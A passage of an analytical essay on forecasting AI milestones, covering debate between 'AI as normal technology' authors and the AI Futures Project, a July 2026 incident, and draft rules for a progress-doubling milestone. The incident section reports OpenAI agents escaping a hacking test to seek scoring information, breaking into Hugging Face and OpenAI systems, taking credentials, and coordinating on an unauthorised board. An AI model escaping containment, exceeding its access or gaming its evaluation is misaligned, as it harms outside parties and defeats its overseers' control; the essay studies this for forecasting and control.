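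Their argument about danger depends on distinguishing capability from power. Capability is how well a system solves specified tasks, while power is its ability to change the world around it, which depends on what people connect it to and let it do. On this view, no level of capability makes human control impossible, because people can keep limiting the power of very capable systems.

The complaint about visibility applies to most of the narrower milestones. A superhuman AI researcher, for example, could exist for months before outsiders knew. But Narayanan and Kapoor treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself, as a special case. They think it might cause some abrupt effects even if the rest of the economy adopts AI slowly, and they want early-warning systems for it. They say definitions of AGI don't provide such a warning, because AGI could arrive long before or long after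 recursive self-improvement. That is a reason to track milestones like Anthropic's doubling, and they gave it before any company had reported such a milestone.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that fast growth needs no sudden jump. The project's own models use exponential and faster-than-exponential curves, which are continuous. The paper compares them to the face of Mount Everest, which is also continuous, though "you still wouldn’t want to ski down it". A threshold on a continuous curve is useful for deciding when to act, just as a town needs a flood mark to know when to evacuate, even though the water doesn't change when it reaches the mark.

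The project also disputes that slow adoption is relevant to its scenario, which depends mainly on AI companies, governments and armed forces. It expects the most aggressive users to determine the pace. AI companies are lightly regulated and already use their newest models, so a hospital that takes ten years to adopt a diagnostic tool does not slow them down.

This reply is strongest for AI research. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan argues that AI often has to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside real organisations, which limits how quickly it can improve. Cotra wonders whether skills learned where data is plentiful might transfer instead. In AI research, the real organisation is the AI company itself, which can let its agents practise on its own work all day. The limit could be severe in medicine or law, and the rewritten argument works only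 if the gains spread to at least some abilities outside research.

In November 2025 the two camps jointly wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", a system that can learn, adapt and cooperate at least as well as top humans and do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. They all thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. They also expected AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That already looks doubtful for mathematics, where OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced hundreds of results in 2026.

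The joint text quotes Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledging that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. So the two sides agree on a milestone that would count against one of them. They also called for measurements that could distinguish in advance between the futures they predict.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a hacking test and were looking for information on how the test was scored. About 700 agents attacked over six days, and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, according to METR's findings as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

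Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the company's security monitoring tool.

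None of the seven milestones had clearly happened by then, so even a forecaster who had dated all seven correctly would have had no warning of the intrusion. The best measured time horizon was about 16 hours, far short of a month, and even Kokotajlo's August forecast put the automated coder more than a year away. In June, Anthropic had written of recursive self-improvement, "We are not there yet". OpenAI did not announce its research intern until September. METR later thought that Anthropic's July models might have crossed the doubling threshold, but the agents in this case belonged to OpenAI.

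OpenAI called the intrusion an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, consider the harms from this and similar incidents relatively small, and describe the agents as far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and suspected an AI agent. Losing control of its servers is still a serious harm to a company that had no part in the test. The incident shows that AI can attack outsiders without the milestones, but it was far less severe than the catastrophes that danger arguments describe, so it cannot show that a takeover is possible without them.

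The milestones missed this event partly because most of them concern research and programming. METR's horizon also measures what one agent can do on a task with no opponents, so it doesn't cover what 700 agents can do by sharing discoveries. To see the event coming, a forecaster would have needed a milestone for breaking into defended computers and some measure of how well companies contain the agents they test.

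Kapoor and Narayanan think known methods of control would have prevented the intrusion. If they are right, the intrusion supports their distinction between capability and power, because the harm depended on what OpenAI's precautions let the agents reach. But it also weakens their optimism about the companies. They admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, paid too little attention to the risks of testing, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking while remaining weak elsewhere. They still think the intrusion supports their expectation that rogue behaviour will become visible before it becomes very harmful, though that depends on agents continuing to hide badly.

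The investigation had the same problem with evidence as the milestones. OpenAI (2026) promised a technical report and said that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, would assess the models' behaviour. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. That excluded the earlier warning signs and the agents' discovery on July 19 of a weakness in a machine underlying their test environment.

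### Writing the rules for one milestone

Anthropic's doubling case scores at least medium on all three tests, so it is the best candidate for proper resolution criteria. Anthropic's version lets the company count what it expects from future models. In the draft below, only measured progress counts, and the question is whether AI will double the pace of progress at any of three companies by the end of 2028.

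| Element | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Company | Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, each on its own record |
| Measure | Points gained per year on the Epoch Capabilities Index by the company's best model, released or not, using the version of the index from the day the question opens |
| Baseline | The company's fastest 18 months between March 2023 and October 2025 |
| Period | Any 12 months ending by December 31, 2028, with a pace at least twice the baseline |
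| Cause | At least two of three judges conclude that AI supplied more than half of the increase |
| Judge | Three evaluators from different organisations that take no money from the company, with access to unredacted records and a duty to publish their votes |
| Fallback | If a company refuses access, the judges use its public models and label the result as less certain. If the index stops working, they use a replacement named in advance. If a company suspends its largest training runs for more than 60 days in total, its question is void |

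Epoch's index replaces Anthropic's own version because a company should not control the measure of its own progress. The baseline is the fastest earlier period, as in Anthropic's policy. That period includes the arrival of reasoning models, so another breakthrough of that size by humans would not count as a doubling.

On the evidence of November 2026, the answer for Anthropic under these rules would probably be "no", although the company had declared its own threshold met. METR estimated a ratio of 1.9 against a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025. The fastest 18 months would be at least about as fast as that period, so using them as the baseline would leave the ratio at 1.9 or lower. METR's 80% guess would easily satisfy the rule about cause.

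The rules use the central estimate, which is a weakness when the data is this noisy. METR's 95% interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so chance could have put the estimate on either side of the threshold of 2. Requiring the whole interval to lie above 2 would prevent a "yes" that was due to chance, but with data this noisy, the central estimate would then have to reach about 2.5.

A 12-month period also delays the answer. If the pace doubled on January 1, 2027, the judges could not confirm it until the end of the year, when the company would already have made two years of progress at the old pace. A six-month period would halve the delay but leave fewer models to measure.

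The draft leaves out companies in China and any other laboratory it doesn't name. It doesn't measure progress on work that a program can't score. It decides attribution by vote, which settles the question without showing that the majority is right. A company that wanted to avoid a "yes" could refuse access, and the fallback would miss its unreleased models.

The rule about suspended training also has a drawback. It would void some of the cases in which the pace had doubled, because companies are most likely to stop training when their progress frightens them. Counting those cases as "no" would be worse, because forecasters who had correctly predicted dangerous progress would lose points when a company acted on the danger.
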